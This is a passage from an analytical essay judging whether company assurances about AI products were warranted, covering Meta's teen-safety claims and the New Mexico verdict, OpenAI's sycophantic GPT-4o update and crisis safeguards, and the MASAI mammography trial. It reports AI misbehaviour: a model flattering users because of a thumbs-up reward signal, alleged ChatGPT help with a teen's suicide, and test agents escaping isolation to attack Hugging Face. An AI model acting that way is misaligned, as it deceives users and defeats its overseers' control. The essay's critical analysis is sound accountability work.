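|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of bullying | 21.8% | 11.8% | 8.6% | 14.4% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21.3% | 27.4% | 14.6% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13.2% | | |

The corrected figures for bullying and negative comparison fall between those for girls and boys, as they should. The corrected figure for sexual advances matches the 13% that Instagram's researchers settled on. Bejar gave the Senate both that figure and the original 24.4%.

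The 13% figure has other weaknesses. The survey did not define an unwanted sexual advance, so respondents may have counted anything from a clumsy compliment to a demand for nude photographs. About a third of respondents quit before the last question, which asked their age. If young teenagers quit at the same rate, and none of those who quit had received an advance, the figure for a single week would still be about 9%.

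Among users of all ages who reported one of these advances, 93.8% said it came from someone they didn't know and 68.6% said it happened in direct messages. Even an accurate prevalence figure for posts would therefore leave out most of the advances.

The survey also tested whether Instagram's recent safety work had helped. It compared ordinary users with a control group that had not received the changes Instagram's well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. Users with the changes reported seeing fewer upsetting violent images and having less trouble posting, but also worrying more about their data. These were the only significant differences among the problems the teams were working on, although the sample was sized to detect differences of one percentage point.

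### What the executives knew

Bejar emailed Zuckerberg, Mosseri and two other senior executives. He praised the company's "great work in driving down prevalence" but asked what would follow if rule-breaking content accounted for only a small part of what harmed people. He also wrote that 1% of those who had a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took the content down in 2% of those cases.

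Bejar said that Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, expressed sympathy for his daughter, that Mosseri asked for a meeting, and that Zuckerberg never replied. Bejar later sent the corrected percentages to Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who then had evidence that about 13% of the app's youngest permitted users received unwanted sexual advances each week. Meta could still have good grounds for claiming that few views were of content that broke its rules, but not for using that claim to assure parents that teenagers rarely had bad experiences.

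### Ranking, predators and age checks

Some of the trial evidence concerned Meta's recommendation algorithms. In a June 2019 document, Meta's staff reported that people who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts and for photos of teenagers, and that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In October 2020 an employee wrote in a chat that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the adult-minor connections that broke Meta's rules.

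The first finding is the strongest evidence against the algorithm, because it links what a user did to what the system then recommended. A model that predicts engagement will suggest children to an adult who seeks out children, unless it is designed not to. The percentages are harder to interpret. The 26% should be compared with the figure for other adults, which the judge's ruling doesn't include. If People You May Know produced 80% of all new connections, it would be no more dangerous than other ways of meeting people, though it would still be the obvious place to start fixing the problem.

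Other evidence had little to do with ranking:

- Whether a stranger can send a teenager a message depends on the app's settings. A recommendation may have introduced them, but the survey didn't trace this.
- Keeping out children under 13 depends on age checks, which are difficult because few children that young have identification.
- Removing harmful posts and responding to complaints is moderation. Bejar told the Senate in 2023 that, as far as he could determine, minors still had no way to flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances.
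- Notifications and endless scrolling affect how long people stay. In 2022 Meta's researchers found signs of problematic use in 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram each week.

A better ranking formula would not fix most of these problems, and better age checks would not stop a feed from promoting harmful posts to 16-year-olds. An assurance that teenagers are safe covers all of these problems, so Meta needed evidence about each one.

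### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023 under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. State investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations the accounts received and how Meta responded. The trial lasted nearly seven weeks, and the jury deliberated for one day before returning its verdict on 24 March 2026. Since the suit was filed, plaintiffs have used a similar legal theory against OpenAI over statements about ChatGPT's safety.

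The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices, which took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. It also found that Meta had acted wilfully, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). MLex reported that the jury counted 37,500 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, and that its similar finding on the second claim doubled the total:

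37,500 × $5,000 × 2 = $375 million

The 37,500 is a count of people, not of false statements. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they hadn't been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. The jury's number equals about a fifth of Instagram's monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state, who averaged about 180,000 from 2018 to 2024. The judge's ruling reports only the total number of violations, not a finding on each statement, so the penalty doesn't show which of the three executives' statements were false or how false they were.

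### Meta's defence

At trial, Meta's lawyers argued that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, though they acknowledged that some gets through. This responds to the criticism that Meta doesn't remove all harmful material, but the jury's complaint was that Meta knew more about the dangers than it told people. Meta said it would appeal.

The defence also depends on whether people could find the disclosures. The First Judicial District Court noted that Meta's home page has no direct link to the section containing the enforcement reports, and that users of the app must go through several menus to reach it. The judge found the prevalence figures insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations, though he did not find them false.

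Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told jurors that the company designs its apps to connect friends and family, "not to try to connect predators". Even if this is true, the apps can be dangerous, because a system that recommends accounts by predicted engagement can connect predators with children against its designers' wishes. By 2019, Meta had reason to worry about this from its own tests.

### The judge's ruling and the appeal

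In May the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, heard the second phase of the case without a jury. On 6 August 2026 he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. He likened the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to the factory's pollution, a comparison he borrowed from Meta's lawyers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment, in addition to the jury's penalty. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but he limited it to five years and reduced Meta's share because other companies had contributed to the harm.

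The nuisance ruling relied on more disputed evidence than the jury's finding about Meta's statements. One expert, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. He based this on published research and on survey data, adjusted for the other causes the survey recorded. The estimate covers every platform, and causes missing from the survey could explain part of it. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm, but the judge thought they had considered too little of the evidence. This dispute does little to undermine the jury's verdict, because a company can mislead people about a risk it knows of even while scientists disagree about how large the risk is.

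The judge ordered several changes for users under 18 in New Mexico. Instagram and Facebook may not recommend these minors' accounts to adults they aren't connected with or let those adults message them. The apps must hide like counts by default, stop most notifications at night and during school hours, and limit use to 90 hours a month across both. Meta must also show teenagers a banner with links to safety information at least once a week. University review boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers qualify for access to data from its platforms.

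But he did not order changes to how posts are ranked. He wrote that the state's proposals for the algorithms were vague and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. He had already held that Section 230 did not block the nuisance claim, because the claim concerned the platforms' design rather than users' posts. For similar reasons, and to avoid putting Meta at a disadvantage against competitors, he let it keep endless scrolling and automatic playing of videos. The ruling therefore allows feeds to keep maximizing engagement, although it found that features designed to do so harm teenagers.

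Meta replied that it had been open about how hard it is to find and remove harmful content, and that it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online". It plans to appeal this ruling too, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

When the New Mexico jury reached its verdict, jurors in Los Angeles were still deliberating in a separate case over whether Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to children. That case was one of three intended to guide thousands of similar lawsuits. Whether Meta's executives had told the truth about safety was not its central question.

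In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in another case about its public statements, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Those statements were about how Meta handled people's data, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, not about the safety of its feeds.

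## OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT's safety

Unlike Meta's feeds, which choose among posts that people have written, a chatbot writes its own, so its maker has to vouch for sentences that don't exist yet. In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter. In less than 24 hours, after some users set out to corrupt it, Tay was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized two days after the launch, according to Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee said in the apology that Microsoft had "stress-tested Tay", as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*. The team had also filtered its output and run user studies, but Lee admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack", according to IBTimes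 UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft may well have stress-tested Tay, but the tests covered only the abuses that the team had thought of, and users found another.

### The flattery update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

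OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score the model's responses to a prompt, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

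Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on approval. If approval has a weight of 20%, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.58. If the weight rises to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

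| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | No problem reported |
| Expert testers | How the model behaves in long hands-on use | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of real users liked the new version | They seemed to like it |
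| Sycophancy evaluation | Flattery and excessive agreement | OpenAI had none for launches |

The A/B test was the least able to catch this fault because it measured user approval, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had supplied the new training signal. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test, whether or not it is honest with them. The result was therefore good evidence only that people liked the update.

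Before launching the new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI had good measurements, but a few testers were uneasy. They were mostly worried about tone and had not named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". That decision is easier to defend than the lack of a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Without a test, OpenAI had no good evidence that the new version followed that rule.

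By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts or the missing evaluation. The software developer Simon Willison had called this account "relatively thin", but in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) he welcomed the longer one of 2 May, comparing it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

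In the second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, but they can check OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

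### Safeguards for people in crisis

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In August, it acknowledged that in some cases GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such cases rare.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) describes the safeguards more fully. Since early 2023 the company had trained its models to respond with empathy and not to give instructions for self-harm. ChatGPT "is trained to" direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. Separate programs called classifiers look for and block responses that break the rules. During very long sessions ChatGPT suggests a break.

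Most of these statements describe process, and a model may still often fail to do what a company trained it to do. The post reports that GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default that month, gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, but it doesn't give either model's failure rate.

In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity.

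OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the weakness in long conversations "over time" but didn't say when. If it had already known for a year, any unqualified description of the safeguards during that year left out something a parent would want to know. If it had only just found out, its earlier descriptions may have been honest, though it should probably have tested long conversations sooner.

### Why short tests mislead

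Suppose each reply to a person in crisis has a 99.5% chance of being safe. If the replies are independent, the chance that 100 in a row are all safe is

0.995^100 ≈ 0.61

So 39% of such conversations would include at least one unsafe reply, even though a tester checking single replies would find only one failure in 200.

The replies are not independent, because a chatbot bases each one on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. The risk may therefore grow. Suppose the chance of an unsafe reply is 0.02% for the first reply, 0.04% for the second and so on, reaching 2% for the hundredth. In conversations of five replies, the average failure rate is 0.06%. A tester who assumed that this rate stayed the same would predict that 94% of 100-reply conversations are entirely safe:

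0.9994^100 ≈ 0.94

The true figure is about 36%. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, the tester would need about 1,000 five-reply conversations.

Failures can also cluster in a few conversations. If 10% of replies are unsafe in one conversation out of 20, and the other 19 have no failures, the average is still 99.5% safe replies. In that case, 95% of 100-reply conversations are entirely safe, rather than 61%. But each of the others contains about ten unsafe replies, and its user may be the one who most needs help. The rate per reply can't distinguish this pattern from the first one, just as Meta's rate per view couldn't show whether harmful posts reached everyone or a few people.

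To vouch for ChatGPT's safety in long conversations, OpenAI needed to test them and count how many contained a serious failure. By October 2025 it had built a set of long test conversations, and it later described new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health.

### The figures of October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were affected, along with results for an updated GPT-5, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people in the table are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, slightly fewer than Dataconomy (2025) reported. A poor response is one that doesn't fully meet OpenAI's own standard.

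| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in poor responses in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Hard test conversations meeting the standard, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

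OpenAI called these conversations "extremely rare", which is true as a share of all conversations. But if 1% of the people showing signs of suicidal planning got a dangerous reply in a given week, that would be 12,000 people. OpenAI didn't publish the percentage, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. These rates would justify very different assurances.

OpenAI acknowledges that the estimates of affected users are also uncertain. Because these cases are so rare, false alarms can make up much of the count. If the detection software found every true case but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users, a true share of 0.10% would appear as 0.15%.

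The clinicians' ratings suggest less progress than OpenAI's other measures. In August the company had said that GPT-5 already gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. If the October update cut the remainder by 65%, the rate would be at most

0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 26%

of GPT-4o's, a fall of about 74%. The clinicians found a fall of 39% for psychosis, mania and similar problems. They were reading difficult conversations rather than typical ones, which could account for some of the gap. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and inconsistent ratings tend to make two models look more alike than they are. Still, the clinicians' figures are the better evidence of the two, because people with relevant training made the judgements, though OpenAI recruited them and wrote the standard.

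As the table shows, the previous version of GPT-5 scored 27% on hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the score is weak evidence of how the model performed in typical use. But the model still often failed in these conversations, even though OpenAI had described it in August as a meaningful improvement.

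OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in long conversations it had selected because they were likely to cause failures. It didn't define reliability. If the figure means that 95% of the conversations had no failures, it is a strong result on a hard test. If 95% of replies were safe, a conversation with 50 replies would be entirely safe only about 8% of the time, assuming failures are independent.

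OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that can alert a person the user has chosen in advance. It also reported that month that giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context had improved its safe-response performance by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, but it still described recognizing risk that emerges only over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge". This statement is more careful than a list of safeguards because users can learn from it where the product is weak.

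### The Raine family's lawsuit

No court has yet decided whether the allegations in the following lawsuits are true. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California on 26 August, the day the company published its account of the safeguards. In their filing, which the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes, the family alleges that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death over many conversations, offered to keep what he told it secret when he considered letting others find out, and wrote a suicide note for him.

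If true, these allegations contradict what most readers would understand from OpenAI's statement that it had trained its models since early 2023 not to help with self-harm and to steer people towards support. OpenAI could have done that training and still had a model that behaved this way after enough messages, and the post it published in response said this could happen. The post didn't name the family, but it referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and promised stronger safeguards in long conversations.

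The family also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. The count alone is hard to interpret, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide crisis line also mentions suicide.

That September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by what the company had done since the suit, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Many other families and users have since sued, and a court has combined some of the mental health cases into one proceeding in California.

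### Florida and the eight states

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint, which also names Altman, challenges several kinds of statement:

- that ChatGPT is safe, including for teenagers, and that safety is "core to our mission"
- that ChatGPT can reliably handle complex tasks, as when Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket"
- that OpenAI tests its products adequately

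The phrase "core to our mission" is close to puffery, since no test could show it to be false. The claims about teenagers and testing are more specific. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's 2024 launch to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of safety testing into a week, and went ahead after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Internal records could largely settle whether these allegations are true. For now, the complaint relies heavily on press reports and other people's lawsuits, and several of the studies it cites covered AI chatbots in general.

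The complaint lists Adam Raine among the people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect" and then quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission concerned the update of 24 April 2025. By the complaint's account, Adam died on the day of a talk by Altman that was online by 15 April, so he can't have used the updated version. Earlier versions may also have been too agreeable, and OpenAI had been discussing that risk, but the admission doesn't prove that they were.

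The complaint also describes two men accused of killings in Florida who had asked ChatGPT questions. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support. Even if that is true, ChatGPT could still have given dangerous answers elsewhere in the same conversations, so the reply doesn't settle whether the product was safe.

On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety and used the same kind of consumer-protection law as New Mexico's case against Meta. Xinhua (2026) reports in *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers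 about safety and failing to disclose known risks. The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice.

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, summarized the alleged falsehood as "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including a version for teenagers introduced in August, and that "no system can be perfect". This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a chatbot never to fail, but it is less useful against the charge that OpenAI failed to disclose known risks. That charge depends on what OpenAI knew about matters such as long conversations and when it told the public. The states will also have to show which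 of OpenAI's statements amounted to a promise that ChatGPT was safe.

### California and the escaped agents

California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns models that OpenAI was still testing. In July, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) got out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

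The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that its test environments were secure enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage. The introduction to the complaint paraphrases these assurances, but a court will need the exact words, because a claim that OpenAI monitors its models is much easier to defend than a claim that they can't get out.

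OpenAI has acknowledged that the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, this is the strongest evidence that it broke the promise, because a company watching constantly should have noticed hundreds of its agents attacking another firm. California also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

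In August, 15 states demanded more openness about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI published a report on 26 August and said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring. California alleges that the company later told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total doesn't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, because a brief lapse that harmed nobody and a break-in at another company could each count as one. California says OpenAI refused to provide the details needed to tell them apart.

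OpenAI responded to California's suit by saying that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and its notices to affected organizations. It also said that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. California's claim of deception depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own controls, even if other laboratories have the same problem.

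## What separated warranted assurances from unwarranted ones

California's case against OpenAI depends on exactly what the company promised about its tests, and wording matters just as much in the other cases. Several companies made one claim that their evidence supported and another that it didn't, so the table gives a verdict on each claim rather than each company. "Undecided" means the public evidence doesn't show whether the company had good grounds for the claim.

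| Claim | Evidence held | Match between test and use | Who could check | Disclosure of bad news | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first sepsis model: AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Records from three health systems | Poor: billing codes, onset dated from treatment | Customers | Disputed the Michigan study | Not as a claim of early warning |
| Epic, second model: AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 | Tests at three sites | Good, apart from some excluded cases | Customers | Told researchers when early scores are unreliable | Yes |
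| LexisNexis: "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Probably a check that each linked case exists | Poor: a real case may not support the answer | Users, one answer at a time | Said it did not promise perfection | Perhaps, if it means only that the cases exist |
| Thomson Reuters: "We avoid" hallucinations | Hundreds of graded test questions | Unknown | Users, one answer at a time | Warned of inaccuracies on the tool's homepage | No |
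| Tyndaris: extensive backtesting and live testing of K1 | Disputed | Unknown | Tyndaris and its software supplier | Unknown | Undecided |
| Zillow: better pricing models helped cause record purchases | Not public | Poor: purchases don't measure forecasting | Zillow | Did not reveal manual overlays until November 2021 | Undecided |
| Tesla: "Full Self-Driving" | None that the cars could drive unsupervised | Poor | Any driver | Warned drivers to supervise | No |
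| Tesla: "7x fewer" major collisions | Billions of miles | Poor: different crash definitions, roads and cars | Outsiders, in part | Redacted its crash reports | No, though a smaller advantage is likely |
| Cruise: 65% fewer collisions than human drivers | A million miles | Fair | Outsiders, in part | Reported 36 collisions | Only against one estimate for ride-hail drivers |
| Cruise: the taxi stopped "immediately" | Video of the dragging | Does not apply | Anyone with the full video | Withheld the dragging from the press | No, once leaders had discussed the dragging |
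| Waymo: 82% fewer injury crashes | 271 million miles | Good | Outsiders, except for the mileage | Publishes its crash list | Yes, though the exact figure is uncertain |
| Meta: few views are of posts that break its rules | Its own estimates | Poor for judging teenagers' safety | Meta | Kept its survey of teenagers internal | Probably, but not as a claim that teenagers are safe |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT "is trained to" direct people in crisis to help | Training since early 2023 | Poor for long conversations | Outsiders, but without failure rates | Admitted the weakness in August 2025 | For the training, not for the result |
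| OpenAI: constant oversight of its tests (as California alleges) | Not public | Unknown | OpenAI | Allegedly disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents | Undecided |

Claims held up best when the system was tested under conditions similar to those in which it was used. This follows partly from the definition of a warranted assurance. Precise wording, a sensible denominator, outside testing and openness to critics also helped, but each has at least one exception.

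### Signs of a warranted claim, and their exceptions

A precise claim is easier to test than a vague one, but a company can be precise without having the evidence. Tesla's "7x fewer" is as precise as Waymo's 82%. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which examined 283 reported failures of AI and data-driven products, gives a similar example. In 2018 Microsoft announced Chinese-to-English machine translation with "equal accuracy to humans", but outside researchers found that the software fell short when they judged whole documents or compared it with expert translators. Zillow's word "progress" is hard to measure, but vague wording has not kept the company out of court.

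The right denominator for a rate depends on the question being asked. Parents worried about what their children saw on Meta's apps needed a denominator other than views. Miles were the right denominator for Waymo's claim about injuries, but not for judging how its taxis behave around stopped school buses.

External validation at Michigan exposed the weakness of Epic's first model. The earlier Colorado study was also external, but its AUC was not far below Epic's range. It had counted sepsis by diagnosis codes, as Epic had, so it shared a flaw that an external study might have caught. Externally validating a model's AUC also may not tell a buyer which alert threshold to use. Epic's AUC for its second model held up at four health systems, but Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's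 threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few.

Critics can more easily find out whether a claim is warranted when they have access to the evidence. This helped Waymo, because outsiders could redo its arithmetic. But someone also needs the time, the skill and a reason to look. Epic's customers had the formula and a tool for testing the model, but the first independent validation appeared only in 2021, three years after the model's release. Access also doesn't make a claim warranted. Any Tesla owner could see that the car needed supervision, but that did not justify the name "Full Self-Driving".

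Cruise and Meta held evidence that contradicted their public statements, the clearest sign of an unwarranted assurance. Doubts among staff are weaker evidence, because a large company nearly always employs someone who has them. The testers who felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o gave OpenAI good reason to investigate, but their unease did not establish that the model was sycophantic. A company can also lack contrary evidence because it never looked for any, so that lack alone does not make an assurance warranted.

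### Not testing, testing the wrong thing and knowing otherwise

Raji and colleagues sort failures mainly by what went wrong with the product: the task was impossible, the engineering was poor, the system broke down in use, or someone misdescribed what it could do. What the company knew is more useful for judging an assurance. The company may never have run the relevant test, may have tested something else, or may have known the claim was wrong.

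OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy. Such gaps are common in medicine too. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the US figures in its title. A company that hasn't tested a claim should do so before making it, even though testing is expensive.

Epic did test its first model. Raji and colleagues suggest that the testing before release may have been insufficient, but the main problem was the choice of measure. Testing on ten times as many patients with the same definition of sepsis would have made the result more precise without fixing that problem. Epic needed a different measure, chosen with the product's use in mind.

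European radiology products have a milder form of this problem. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of 173 certified products had at least one peer-reviewed paper about them by 2023, up from 36% of 100 in 2020. But only 31% had a study of how the software affected radiologists' diagnoses, patients' treatment and health, or costs. Most of the newer papers measured the software's accuracy on its own, and fewer than half were independent of the vendor.

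Cruise's leaders already knew about the dragging when they decided against correcting the press statement, so more testing would not have helped. Meta's executives likewise had their own survey. Amazon's sale of facial recognition to American police is a less clear example. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used the software to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots and got 28 false matches at the default setting. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence before accepting a match. According to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise them was buried in manuals that users did not read. When a company has information that contradicts its assurances, the remedy is a duty to disclose it, with penalties large enough to affect the company's decisions.

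A statement can fail in one of these ways at first and in another later, even if its wording doesn't change. Cruise's claim of a "complete stop" was probably an honest mistake at midnight, but it was misleading by the next morning. Epic's figure rested on the wrong test from the start, and after the 2019 Colorado study the company also had some reason to know that. An investigator therefore needs to know when each piece of evidence appeared as well as what it showed.

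A true claim can also be worth little. Raji and colleagues point out that a product may meet its vendor's claims and still fail at the job, because the vendor chose the specification. LexisNexis's promise about "linked" citations is an example. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that machine-learning researchers overclaim too, often promising social benefits with little or no evidence.

### The Swedish mammography trial

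ScreenPoint Medical sells Transpara, an AI system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. The evidence for Transpara is much stronger than most of that in the eight cases, but the company still claimed more than it could support.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a registered trial in Sweden's screening programme. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, Transpara rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the rest. The trial therefore tested the software together with radiologists, as screening programmes would use it. The Swedish government and cancer organizations paid for the research.

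The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and either before the next round or within two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw numbers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
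| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to test whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a set margin, here 20%, not to show a reduction. Since the interval ends at 18%, Transpara narrowly passed this non-inferiority test. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 570,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

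ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) announced a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in its headline and gave no confidence interval or p-value. The trial supports some of the company's claims but not others.

| ScreenPoint's claim | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|
| 29% more cancers found at screening | Yes: 338 against 262 |
| No increase in false positives | Yes: specificity was the same |
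| 12% fewer interval cancers | No: the true change could be a rise |
| 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers | No: there were 43 against 59, and luck alone would produce so large a gap more than one time in ten |
| Works despite differences in patients' ethnicity and radiologists' experience | No: the researchers did not record ethnicity, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced |
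| 44% less reading for radiologists | Only where two radiologists normally read each scan |

ScreenPoint cites more than 55 papers, so it may have other evidence for the claim about ethnicity and experience. ecancer, which credits The Lancet as its source, also overstated the main result by writing that the AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. By April, ScreenPoint was more careful. In ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026), a table calls the 12% "descriptive", and the company acknowledges that American clinics, where one radiologist reads each scan, would save less work. But the opening paragraph still credits Transpara with contributing to a 12% reduction.

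The gain in sensitivity also needs careful reading. Sensitivity with AI was 338 / (338 + 82). The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to

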